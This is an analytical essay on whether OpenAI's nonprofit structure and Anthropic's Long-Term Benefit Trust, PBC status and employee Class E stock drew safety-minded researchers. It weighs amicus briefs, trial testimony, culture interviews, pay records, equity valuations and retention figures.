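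Markov went further in a separate declaration, writing that he had come to see the Charter as a smoke screen that helped OpenAI "attract and retain idealistic talent" but did not really restrain its growth. He began to think this after learning that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticize it. Altman told staff that he had not known about this practice, but documents with his signature later emerged. Markov concluded that Altman had lied about the agreements and was probably lying about other important matters, including his commitment to the Charter.

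Markov's declaration supports the claim that the Charter appealed to idealistic people, since the Charter could hardly have misled them otherwise. The declaration is weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders wrote the Charter to attract such people. According to Goldman, Markov inferred that motive from Altman's conduct over the exit agreements and from the later restructuring plan, but the leaders could have believed in the Charter in 2018 and found it inconvenient in 2024.

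He was also writing about the Charter, and the legal structure may have been harder to remove than he expected. Six months after his declaration, the attorneys general used OpenAI's charitable status to keep the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI (2025) also requires the new company to publish the Charter, so recruits can still read it.

### How much weight the brief can bear

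The twelve people who signed the brief are a small part of OpenAI's staff over seven years, and they chose to come forward. Suppose OpenAI had hired 1,000 people in that time. The brief could have drawn twelve signatures whether 30 of them or 300 cared about nonprofit control, because those who cared would have been the most likely to sign. The signatories' jobs make this problem worse for a study of all OpenAI's researchers, but it matters less for a study of the safety-minded ones.

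The twelve were also recalling their decisions after leaving the company. Some had criticized it publicly, and by 2025 they were trying to stop a restructuring that would have removed nonprofit control. They might therefore have remembered the structure as more important to their decisions than it had seemed at the time. The brief's claim about people who turned down other offers is particularly hard to check, because the press accounts give no names, dates or terms. A candidate might have preferred OpenAI to Google for the colleagues or the equity and mentioned governance as one reason among several.

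Self-interest is a less convincing objection. OpenAI pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Markov did, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also said on social media that his position had nothing to do with supporting Musk. Some of the twelve signed Not for Private Gain's open letter later that month, and according to Fortune, none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked at Anthropic.

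The statement about what recruiters commonly told candidates is stronger evidence than the statements about motive, because many current and former employees would have witnessed this repeated practice and OpenAI could have contradicted the statement if it were false. OpenAI replied to reporters that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", that its mission would stay the same, and that Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, were already PBCs, the structure it planned to adopt. It did not dispute the account of recruiting or address the former employees' main objection, which was that under the plan at the time the nonprofit would have survived as a shareholder without control.

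The comparison with Anthropic is also awkward for OpenAI because recruiters may have spent years telling candidates that OpenAI's governance was better than Anthropic's, and the company was now defending its plan by arguing that the two would be alike.

### The lawsuit did not settle what recruits were promised

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief. She explained in a footnote, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She did not find the assertions false. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that courts usually want outsiders to offer a legal perspective. Facts are supposed to come in as evidence, under rules that let the other side challenge them.

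One of the twelve, Campbell, did face such a challenge when she testified for Musk at the trial in Oakland in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the company was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021, with frequent discussion of AGI and safety, and she thought it later became more like a product company. Neither outlet reported that she gave nonprofit control as a reason for joining, so her testimony is better evidence that the mission and research culture attracted her than that the structure did.

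Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of money. But she testified that computing power on that scale was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", and that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission at all. Someone who understood the mission this way would have had little sympathy for the argument that OpenAI had to loosen its structure to keep up with Google.

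Tasha McCauley, who joined the nonprofit's board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure because it seemed designed to resist pressure from investors. She later found that it worked only if the chief executive kept the board informed, and she no longer trusted Altman to do so. McCauley was a director, not a researcher, but her testimony shows that the structure could appeal to someone who had thought about governance. Sutskever, by contrast, testified that he considered OpenAI's mission larger than its structure, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

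Most of the trial concerned promises to Musk. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever or make everything open source (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brockman testified that he had never made Musk such a commitment (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). Even if both were right, recruiters could have told candidates something different.

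The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. Because the claims were filed too late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, and it did not have to consider what the company owed to people who had joined because of them.

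### How well the three claims hold up for OpenAI

OpenAI very likely advertised its structure to recruits. The founders wrote about "the structure" in drafts intended for researchers, and Altman put the capped-profit company's safeguards and a hiring notice in the same announcement. For 2020 to 2024, the evidence comes from former employees, and there seems to be no published recruiting email or script to confirm their account. But OpenAI had ample opportunity to deny it and responded to a different point instead.

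The structure probably influenced a few safety-minded recruits, but the evidence is thin. Apart from the brief, the most telling remark comes from Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI. The Decoder quoted his response to the restructuring plan: "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." He added that the nonprofit needed to uphold the mission. Leike evidently thought nonprofit control was part of the bargain, but he may not have joined because of it. Nobody has published a statement, made at the time of an offer, in which a recruit said they chose OpenAI over a better-paid job because of its legal form.

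The evidence is mostly against the idea that OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit structure in order to recruit. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. Not for Private Gain opposed OpenAI on almost everything else, but it also traced the choice to the founders' beliefs about the public good. It said they feared that a company with a profit motive would harm the public if it developed AGI, and that they wanted a legally enforceable duty to prevent this. Neither side gave recruiting as a reason, though either could have if it had been an important one.

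The founders' emails show that Altman was thinking about staff when he first suggested a nonprofit, and that by 2018 Brockman saw nonprofit status as a source of moral authority that OpenAI should try to keep. But when the founders wrote explicitly about what would help recruiting, they mentioned Musk's support, higher pay, the launch announcement and open research. By 2017 they saw the nonprofit as an obstacle. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that they decided they needed a for-profit to raise large sums and attract top talent. They seem to have chosen a charity for reasons other than recruiting and then found that it appealed to some researchers, while the pay it could offer put off others.

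## How does Anthropic recruit for mission, and what part does its trust play?

Anthropic recruits on its mission at least as openly as OpenAI did, but it tells candidates much less about its legal structure. Its careers page in November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, uses the word "mission" six times and "safety" three times. The page mentions neither the public benefit corporation nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it uses the word "trust" only to describe how colleagues get along.

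### What candidates read

Anthropic tells candidates on its careers page that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions" and that every employee takes personal ownership of it. Much of the rest of the page describes colleagues as kind, direct and low on ego, and lists benefits that include equity and matched donations. Anthropic also promises a "race to the top" on safety, in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems, and adds that "the market agrees". An earlier version from July 2025, Anthropic's *Join the team*, also told staff to put the mission first, so the wording predates the company's preparations to sell shares.

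"Final arbiter" is a stronger commitment than the law requires. Anthropic told investors on the cover of its October 2026 filing that it must balance its public benefit against other interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must now consider only the mission on safety and security questions. A candidate who compared only Anthropic's careers page with OpenAI's legal documents could easily misjudge which company is more strictly bound to its mission.

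Investors learned about the trust and the founders' special share from the same cover page. Anthropic had to tell investors who would control the company, but it could choose what to tell job candidates. When it advertised for someone to recruit machine learning researchers, the listed duties included improving its reputation with scientists to "showcase our mission". The mission was therefore a deliberate recruiting theme, and the advertisement suggests that the company did not think of the trust as one.

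But recruiters may say more in conversation than the company publishes, and Anthropic sets aside time in interviews for candidates' questions. People who follow AI safety would also have come across the trust elsewhere. The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* observed that when Anthropic brings up the trust, it is mostly to argue that the company can put safety and shared benefits above profit. Anthropic made that argument to the public, which includes future applicants.

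### Who could have known about the trust

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, more than two years after its founding. The trust could have attracted people who joined before then only if they knew it was planned.

Recruits could certainly have known about the PBC, because Delaware supplies company certificates on request. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's earliest certificate, from 2021, which commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Reading it would not have told recruits much, though, because a plain PBC binds its directors only loosely.

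Anthropic's investment documents from 2021, which were not public, included a forerunner of the trust that was not due to elect a director until 2023. When Anthropic announced the final version, it wrote that it had been developing the structure "since the birth of Anthropic" and was now sharing "more details", so it had presumably mentioned the idea before. The company was small and had seven founders, who could easily have described the plan to candidates, but no recruiting message from those years that mentions it seems to be public.

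Early recruits who had worked with the founders at OpenAI also had less need for a legal guarantee. The trust would have mattered more to later recruits, who knew the founders only by reputation.

Even after the announcement, candidates were weighing Anthropic's promise that the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect directors and would choose a majority within four years. Anthropic kept that promise in April 2026, but a researcher who joined in 2024 had to rely on a trust that had not yet chosen a majority of the board. That researcher also could not have known that the founders would later take 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, a plan the press first reported in September 2026.

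### An interview about values

Anthropic also tests whether candidates share its mission. Axios' *Scoop* reported in August 2026 that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee explained that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could account for the difference. Candidates must also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

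Accounts differ on when Anthropic's interviewers began asking the question about stock. Two former employees told Axios that it had not previously been part of the process, but candidates were describing it in 2025 on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, said in a video from about 2024 that the company had held a culture interview "since day one". All of these accounts could be true if the interview is old, the question is newer, and the two former employees left before interviewers began asking it. The question also became harder as the company grew, since a candidate in 2021 could easily have accepted losing shares that might never be worth anything.

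The stock question is limited as a screen because candidates who don't mean it can say they would accept a worthless stock grant as easily as those who do, especially before they own any of the stock.

Suppose 100 candidates reach the interview, and 40 of them really would accept the loss. Interviewers pass 36 of those 40 and are fooled by 18 of the other 60. Two-thirds of those who pass are then sincere, up from 40% before the interview. If the insincere candidates prepare and 48 of them pass, the sincere share of those who pass falls to 43%, barely higher than before the interview.

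Some candidates have strong financial reasons to prepare. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that people were spending more than $4,000 on private coaching. The founder of one interview-preparation company said this made sense if it raised someone's salary by $200,000. Much of the coaching consists of mock interviews with engineers and probably concerns programming more than ethics. News coverage may have made the culture interview easier to rehearse for than coaching has, since anyone can now read the question for free and work out what Anthropic would like to hear.

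Honest candidates may also do badly. One applicant wrote on Blind that they had told their interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they added. If interviewers turned away half of the 40 sincere candidates for this kind of frankness, and still passed 48 prepared ones, only 29% of those who passed would be sincere, a smaller share than Anthropic could expect from choosing at random.

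That applicant could still care a great deal about safety. Few people would be pleased to lose most of their savings, even if they would vote for the decision that caused the loss. If Anthropic ever did stop for safety reasons, it would need its staff to accept the decision and not organize against it, and asking applicants how they would feel only partly tests for that. The question about a moral quandary may be more useful, because a candidate who once turned down money or challenged a manager can give details, name people who were there and answer follow-up questions, all of which are harder to rehearse.

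The stock question could still help by informing candidates. Someone who had never considered that Anthropic might stop would learn that its employees think about the possibility, and could withdraw. OpenAI's 2019 agreement with its staff gave a similar warning with legal force, whereas Anthropic's is part of a conversation. Neither warning included a promise that the company would make the sacrifice. The interview is also in tension with the careers page, where candidates read that the market rewards safety.

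#### Offers without negotiation

According to Axios, Anthropic makes candidates one offer and does not negotiate pay. Candidates can therefore show enthusiasm without lowering their offer, which removes the obstacle to an honest interview that Delfgaauw and Dur identified.

Because Anthropic's offers are fixed, it also learns nothing about candidates from bargaining. An employer that negotiates may find that one candidate would take $300,000 while another insists on $500,000, and may guess that the first cares more about the work. When the offer is fixed and the pay is high, both accept, so Anthropic must rely almost entirely on the culture interview to tell them apart.

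A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. This matches the prediction that a growing company runs out of candidates who care about its mission. But it is one anonymous account of what he thinks, and it may not concern researchers at all, since many of Anthropic's openings are for other work. Of the more than 500 jobs the company was advertising in August 2026, Fore counted a little over 60 in AI research and engineering and about 90 in sales.

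### What new staff have given as their reasons

The best-known researchers to join Anthropic have talked about the work and the people. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI in May 2024 and announced on social media that he would continue his research on how to align AI systems much more capable than humans. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, return to hands-on technical work, and do research alongside people deeply engaged with the same topics. Neither announcement mentioned the trust or the PBC.

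Both men left a company under nonprofit control, with capped returns, for one with no cap and a trust that had not yet gained its board majority. If legal structure had been their main concern, they would probably have wanted to know why the looser structure was better, though short public announcements are weak evidence of their views on corporate law. Leike's later complaint about OpenAI's restructuring shows that he did care whether the nonprofit upheld its mission, but he seems to have cared more about where he could do the research.

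Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, gave a much fuller explanation in a post about leaving Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thought companies like Anthropic were building technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He did not think Anthropic was immune to the pressures of racing against rivals, and he argued that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

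These doubts concern the problem that a mission-bound structure is supposed to solve. If Carlsmith had thought the trust could reliably restrain Anthropic when rivals were ahead, he would have had less reason to worry about race pressures. He joined anyway because he thought the work was worth doing. Like the volunteer department heads in Francois's example, he might have had less reason to join if the outcome had been guaranteed.

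All three are unusual in that they were already well known, could have worked almost anywhere and had a say in what they would do. A less prominent researcher, with no personal contacts at the company and less influence over its plans, might depend more on formal safeguards. Such researchers rarely publish their reasons for joining, and the applicants who spoke to Axios or wrote on Blind described the interview but didn't say why they had applied.

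### A vote for employees

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also gave employees a formal role in its governance. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Business Standard, had relayed a report that the company planned a special class of stock for employees that would give them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The filing calls this stock Class E. It goes to employees other than the seven co-founders, carries no right to profits, and lets holders vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI described as specified protections.

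Class E does not let employees elect the board. The trustees choose some directors, and the founders choose the rest through their special share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that one of the trustees' four seats needs an additional approval. Employees who own ordinary shares can vote them alongside other shareholders, but the founders already control the outcome of that vote.

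Class E seems to matter mainly for changing the trust. Before the listing, investors largely held that power. Fortune (2026) described a paper that argued Anthropic's structure was a better model than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post about an earlier charter, quoted what appear to be the thresholds. One way to change the trust's powers required votes from the founders' stock, half of the stock from the first major investment round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all general votes.

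In October 2026, loops found no override of this kind in the charter then in force and concluded that it must be in the private trust agreement. Mowshowitz read the filing later that month and wrote that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

If the old 85% threshold had carried over, the founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, would have needed about 70% of everyone else's votes, including those of large funds and members of the public. Employees' agreement is probably easier to get, since the founders hired them and see them every day. But investors with 49.9% of the general vote can no longer form a majority of it without the founders. The threat to the trust now comes more from people inside the company than from people who bought shares for profit.

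#### Would a recruit rather rely on colleagues or trustees?

If founders need employees' agreement before they can overrule the trust, a researcher deciding whether to join might be reassured, because they gain a safeguard against the founders if they trust their future colleagues. Employees also know things that trustees do not. An engineer can see that a team has skipped a safety test, while a trustee who runs a health charity depends on being told, as Tasha McCauley did on OpenAI's board.

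But employees have much more to lose than the trustees, who own no ordinary stock. Employees' Class E shares have no financial value, but most employees also hold ordinary stock, and a decision to delay a profitable model could cost them a large part of their wealth. In a dispute where safety would be expensive, the employees voting would have a personal financial stake in the outcome, and they would include people who struggled as candidates with the question about worthless stock.

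Management also decides who the voters are. Suppose Anthropic has 2,500 employees with one vote each, a simple majority decides, and 60% would vote to protect the trust. If the company doubles in size and only 30% of the new employees would vote that way, support falls to 45% and the trust loses its protection, even though nobody has changed their mind. This could happen without any plan to weaken the trust, just because the company needed more salespeople. If Amodei's reported doubts about newer staff are right, it may already be happening.

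Trustees do not face this problem, because they choose one another and can renew their terms without limit. They do not report to the chief executive, and employees cannot vote them out individually. But a recruit has no influence over them and cannot read the agreement that defines their powers.

The comparison also depends on what employees can do with their votes. Recruits should welcome a power to block changes to the trust, but a power to help the founders override the trustees would weaken its protection. Mowshowitz's reading suggests that Class E gives employees both powers, because the founders need the employees' support but the two groups together do not need the trustees'. The employee vote is therefore worth something to a safety-minded recruit as an addition to the trust, mainly because it stops the founders from acting alone, but it would be a poor replacement for trustees with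 no money at stake.

The founders' share may not last, either. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share is voted in proportion to the votes of ordinary stockholders. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to be in charge once enough founders have left. A researcher planning a long career at Anthropic therefore has reason to care about who the trustees will be in ten years, while one planning to stay for three years probably has more reason to consider the founders.

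Class E came too late to explain why anyone joined before the autumn of 2026. It could help keep people from then on, but Anthropic does not mention it on the careers page.

### How the three claims fare at Anthropic

**Anthropic advertised its mission to recruits, but there is little sign that it did the same with its structure.** Its careers pages and its advertisement for a recruiter emphasize purpose, safety and colleagues. It has promoted the trust to the public and described it to investors, so many candidates will have heard of it, and interviewers may well discuss it with those who ask. OpenAI's founders praised "the structure" to researchers in drafts that have come out, and twelve former employees have described what its recruiters said. Nothing comparable has come out about Anthropic, perhaps partly because nobody has sued it over its structure and forced it to hand over its founders'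 emails.

**Whether the structure influenced recruits is unknown, and any effect was probably small.** No researcher appears to have said publicly that they chose Anthropic because of the trust. Prominent recruits gave other reasons, and Carlsmith joined despite doubts that the trust evidently did not settle. The trust cannot have attracted people who joined before they knew about it, and for most of its history it was too weak to outvote anyone. It may still have helped by removing an objection. Some researchers might have refused to work for an ordinary investor-controlled company, then chosen among the remaining employers based on colleagues and pay. They might not have applied to Anthropic without the trust, even though they would not list it among their reasons for joining.

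**The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not create the trust to recruit.** In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said that workers, customers and suppliers could look after themselves by bargaining with the company. It designed the trust for the general public, which could not. Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the trust, called it a "modest experiment" that aimed at both profit and the public good. The first known mention of the plan is in documents for investors, where founders would put it if they were worried about what investors might later demand. Class E is the only part of the structure that involves employees directly, and it may have been meant partly to keep staff. But the company has not given that reason, and the founders had a simpler one, since they needed somebody's agreement to overrule the trust and employees were more likely to give it than strangers.

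## Did researchers give up pay to join or stay at OpenAI and Anthropic?

A researcher gives up pay by taking one job when a better-paid one is open to them. The amount given up is the best offer they refused minus the one they accepted, with any stock valued at what they could reasonably expect from it when they chose. Both offers must have gone to the same person, as in the comparison of biologists' job offers, because comparing average pay can miss a real sacrifice or suggest one that nobody made. If a researcher stays after their employer raises their pay to match or approach an outside offer, the raise reduces the amount they gave up.

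Outsiders seldom know both what a researcher earned and what rivals would have paid. OpenAI's early years are a partial exception, because the charity had to publish the pay of its top earners, and the founders' emails show what they believed rivals were paying.

### What OpenAI's first recruits turned down

ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the charity's tax filings, lists $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever in 2016. He told a reporter that he had turned down offers worth "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted, and that others had done the same (Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). If he meant the $1.9 million, the best of those offers was worth at least $3.8 million. But he did not give the figures, and the $1.9 million included a signing bonus. OpenAI paid him $749,000 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, which makes his average about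 $940,000 a year over the three years. Someone judging his sacrifice from the 2018 filing alone would greatly overestimate it, and would probably underestimate it from the 2016 filing alone.

There is better evidence for Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder. Ward wrote in *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI* that Zaremba turned down "borderline crazy" salaries at Google and Facebook to help advance OpenAI's mission. In a February 2016 email to Musk, Greg Brockman put Facebook's offer at about $1.25 million a year, though Facebook had made it verbally and had not sent a letter.

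OpenAI's first offer to its founding team was $175,000 plus Y Combinator stock. In an email, Brockman estimated that 0.12% of Y Combinator's startups was worth $125,000, after a steep discount for the eight years it would take to sell the stock. By his method, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000 a year, which brings the total offer to about $435,000. The email also has figures for three other researchers whom OpenAI hired or hoped to hire.

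| Researcher | Pay elsewhere | OpenAI's offer or pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year from Facebook | About $435,000 a year | Gave up about $815,000 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year from DeepMind | About $435,000 a year | Gained about $185,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 a year at Google | $808,000 for about ten months of 2016 | No visible loss |
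| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook | $300,000 a year | Would have given up $500,000 |

The $100,000 raise each received after the launch would have cut Zaremba's loss to about $715,000 a year. Schulman's result depends on whether the Y Combinator stock is counted. Excluding it, he accepted $75,000 a year less than DeepMind had offered, then came out $25,000 ahead after the raise. He also thought he could have negotiated DeepMind up to $300,000.

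Goodfellow told OpenAI that he was not primarily concerned with money, but wanted to be able to buy a house in an expensive area. OpenAI paid him more in his first ten months than Google had paid him in a year, although the OpenAI figure included a signing bonus and Google may have offered more to keep him. He went back to Google after 11 months.

When OpenAI was recruiting Tulloch, his worry about a pay cut led Musk to call for a higher offer. But Tulloch stayed at Facebook and did not join OpenAI until 2023, when it could offer equity.

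These choices roughly show how much pay each man would give up to work at OpenAI: at least $815,000 a year for Zaremba, if Facebook's verbal offer was firm, and less than $500,000 for Tulloch. An employer can underpay only as much as the last person it needs to hire will accept, so OpenAI could not have staffed a laboratory on Zaremba's terms. Brockman later complained that it was losing people over pay, which suggests that it had run into this problem.

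The sample is also very small and skewed, because tax filings name only the highest-paid staff, who may have given up the least. OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on salaries and benefits for its 52 employees in 2016, and seven of them received about $4 million of it. Some of the other 45 may have turned down much better offers, since Metz reported that AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at large technology companies. The filings do not show how many months each person worked, so dividing the remaining money by 45 would not give their rate of pay.

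The refusals also don't show which part of the job researchers valued more than the extra money. According to Metz, OpenAI told recruits that it would share much of its work and avoid creating technology that could endanger people. Zaremba also became a co-founder of a famous laboratory while still finishing his doctorate, which few employers could have offered him. He told *Wired* in 2016 that the size of the rival offers had put him off, which resembles the Ugandan result, in which high pay changed what people thought the job was for. None of these explanations involves the charity's legal form.

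Several recruits accepted OpenAI's terms in 2016 but soon left when other opportunities came up. Besides Goodfellow, the roboticist Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a company, and Andrej Karpathy left for Tesla. OpenAI had paid Karpathy $424,000 in his last year.

### After 2019, salaries show very little

Once OpenAI could pay staff in equity, its tax filings became almost useless for measuring how much pay they gave up. From 2019, the filings attribute much of the pay to related organizations, and they have no column for equity. The 2022 filing shows about $313,000 for Sutskever, a sixth of what he received in 2016. A reader who didn't know about the equity might mistake that drop for a much larger sacrifice for the mission.

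Equity has since become the larger part of pay. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than any technology startup had paid at a similar stage. In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of company shares to investors.

Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers in August 2026, according to Fore. At its IPO price of $83 a share, the company's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of equity, an average of roughly $44 million each (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*).

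Most Anthropic employees hold far less than $44 million in stock. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. That would put the typical employee around $10 million, with early hires pulling up the average. These figures cover stock accumulated over several years, so they aren't comparable to OpenAI's $1.5 million, which covers one year's awards.

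Most of these gains came after people had decided to join or stay at Anthropic, so the fortunes don't show that nobody there gave up pay. Staff held about 1.8 billion options, each of which lets its owner buy a share at a price fixed when the company granted the option. That price averaged $2.91, and a share was worth $83 at the offering, over 28 times as much. The people who accepted those options could not have counted on that increase.

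### One grant, valued at three moments

Suppose Anthropic gave a researcher $1 million of stock in September 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion. Its shares closed their first day of trading, on November 19, 2026, at $97.17. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives a value of $1.5 trillion for the whole company at the $83 offer price, so the first day's close implies about $1.75 trillion. Ignoring the new shares that Anthropic had issued in the meantime, the grant was then worth

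$1 million × (1,750 ÷ 183) ≈ $9.6 million

Two trading days later the shares had fallen to $87.64 and the grant was worth about $8.7 million.

Now suppose that in September 2025 a rival had offered the same salary and $1.5 million in stock that the researcher could sell immediately. At that month's prices, the researcher gave up $500,000 by choosing Anthropic, but at the first day's close they were about $8.1 million ahead. Neither figure shows the researcher's motive, which depends on what they expected.

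Suppose two researchers, Lena and Omar, both chose Anthropic and received stock then valued at $1 million. Lena thought the stock had a one in five chance of rising tenfold and would otherwise lose three-quarters of its value. She therefore expected the grant to be worth 0.2 × $10 million + 0.8 × $250,000, or $2.2 million, which made Anthropic the better-paid job and gave her enough reason to take it. Omar expected the stock only to hold its value, so he took the job believing he was giving up $500,000. Both now own $9.6 million of stock. Omar still accepted what he thought was a sacrifice, even though the stock rose. If the shares had collapsed instead, Lena's loss would not have meant that she had joined for the mission.

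Outsiders can see the contracts but not what the researchers expected their equity to be worth. This problem is worse in AI than in most industries because a person who thinks AI will soon transform the economy has reason both to worry about its dangers and to expect stock in a leading laboratory to rise sharply. Safety-minded researchers may therefore have been unusually optimistic about their equity.

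A legal structure can also affect the value of the stock. If a researcher thought there was a 10% chance that the trustees would someday stop the company for safety reasons and leave the shares worthless, they should have valued the grant at 10% less. Until 2025, OpenAI's cap on returns similarly limited the payout in the most profitable outcomes. Only researchers who took these restrictions seriously were accepting a package they believed was worth less than its stated value.

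### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from every leading laboratory for a new superintelligence group. Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. A Meta executive told employees that only a few people in senior roles had received anything on that scale, and that the money was not all a signing bonus.

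Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, left for Meta within days of Altman's remark, although Beyer denied that they had received $100 million bonuses. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, followed them and became chief scientist of Meta's new group. OpenAI responded in August by giving special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers.

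Anthropic lost fewer people. One was Joel Pobar, who had spent about a decade at Meta before joining Anthropic. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in July 2025 that many of his staff had turned Meta down and that some would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. He had told staff that Anthropic would not respond to the offers individually. Anthropic assigns each employee a level and pays everyone at that level on the same terms, and Amodei thought it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Meta happened to pick them.

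Employees' refusals of outside offers may be better evidence of motive at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic did not match offers and researchers who stayed gave up the whole difference in pay. OpenAI researchers may have stayed partly because of the August bonus, or because they expected something like it.

But the evidence comes from the two chief executives, who both wanted their remaining staff to feel loyal, and neither reported how many offers Meta made or what they were worth. Three acceptances at Anthropic would suggest that the mission strongly influenced people to stay if Meta had approached 50 of them, but that it had little influence if Meta had made only five firm offers.

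Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by late July the press was reporting talks at a valuation of around $170 billion. A researcher who would lose $10 million of stock by leaving, at the March valuation, could reasonably expect that stock to be worth almost $30 million within weeks. About $10.5 million of stock at the September valuation was worth $100 million after the first day of trading. Few people can have expected that much, but someone optimistic about Anthropic could have turned down a very large offer from Meta for purely financial reasons.

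Their reasons could also have had more to do with Meta than with Anthropic. Meta's AI models had disappointed that spring, and its new group had no track record. A researcher might prefer strong colleagues and a successful project to a larger paycheck without caring who elects the board.

### What the retention figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that also helps its technology startups hire. Its 2025 report on technology workers counted how many people hired at least two years earlier had stayed for two years.

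| Employer | Share still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire built these figures from its own database of professional profiles, which covers hundreds of millions of people. Such profiles can be out of date, and some researchers do not keep one. SignalFire is an investor that promotes its knowledge of the labor market to founders, so it has an interest in publishing striking numbers, though it has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic over OpenAI. A larger limitation is that the retention figures cover all employees, so they cannot show whether the people who stayed were safety-minded, or even researchers.

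Anthropic's figure also covers only people who joined when the company was very young. They had to be hired by about the spring of 2023 to have completed two years by the time of the report. Anthropic had a few hundred employees at most then, many of whom had joined friends.

The ratios may also partly reflect the companies' sizes. Suppose OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and an engineer at either company was equally likely to leave for the other. Three people would then move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. If SignalFire compared raw numbers of moves, a ratio of eight to one would then mean that an engineer at OpenAI was less than three times as likely to switch as an engineer at Anthropic. Anthropic was also growing quickly and had more new jobs to fill relative to its size.

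Even taken at face value, the table does not show that employers with stricter legal structures kept more of their people. DeepMind belongs to Google, an ordinary company, and kept almost as many of its people as Anthropic did. OpenAI was under nonprofit control for the whole period and kept fewer than either. Engineers who left OpenAI for Anthropic moved from a stricter structure to a looser one. If they did so because they thought Anthropic would honor its mission more faithfully, whatever its charter allowed, then the charter was not what attracted them.

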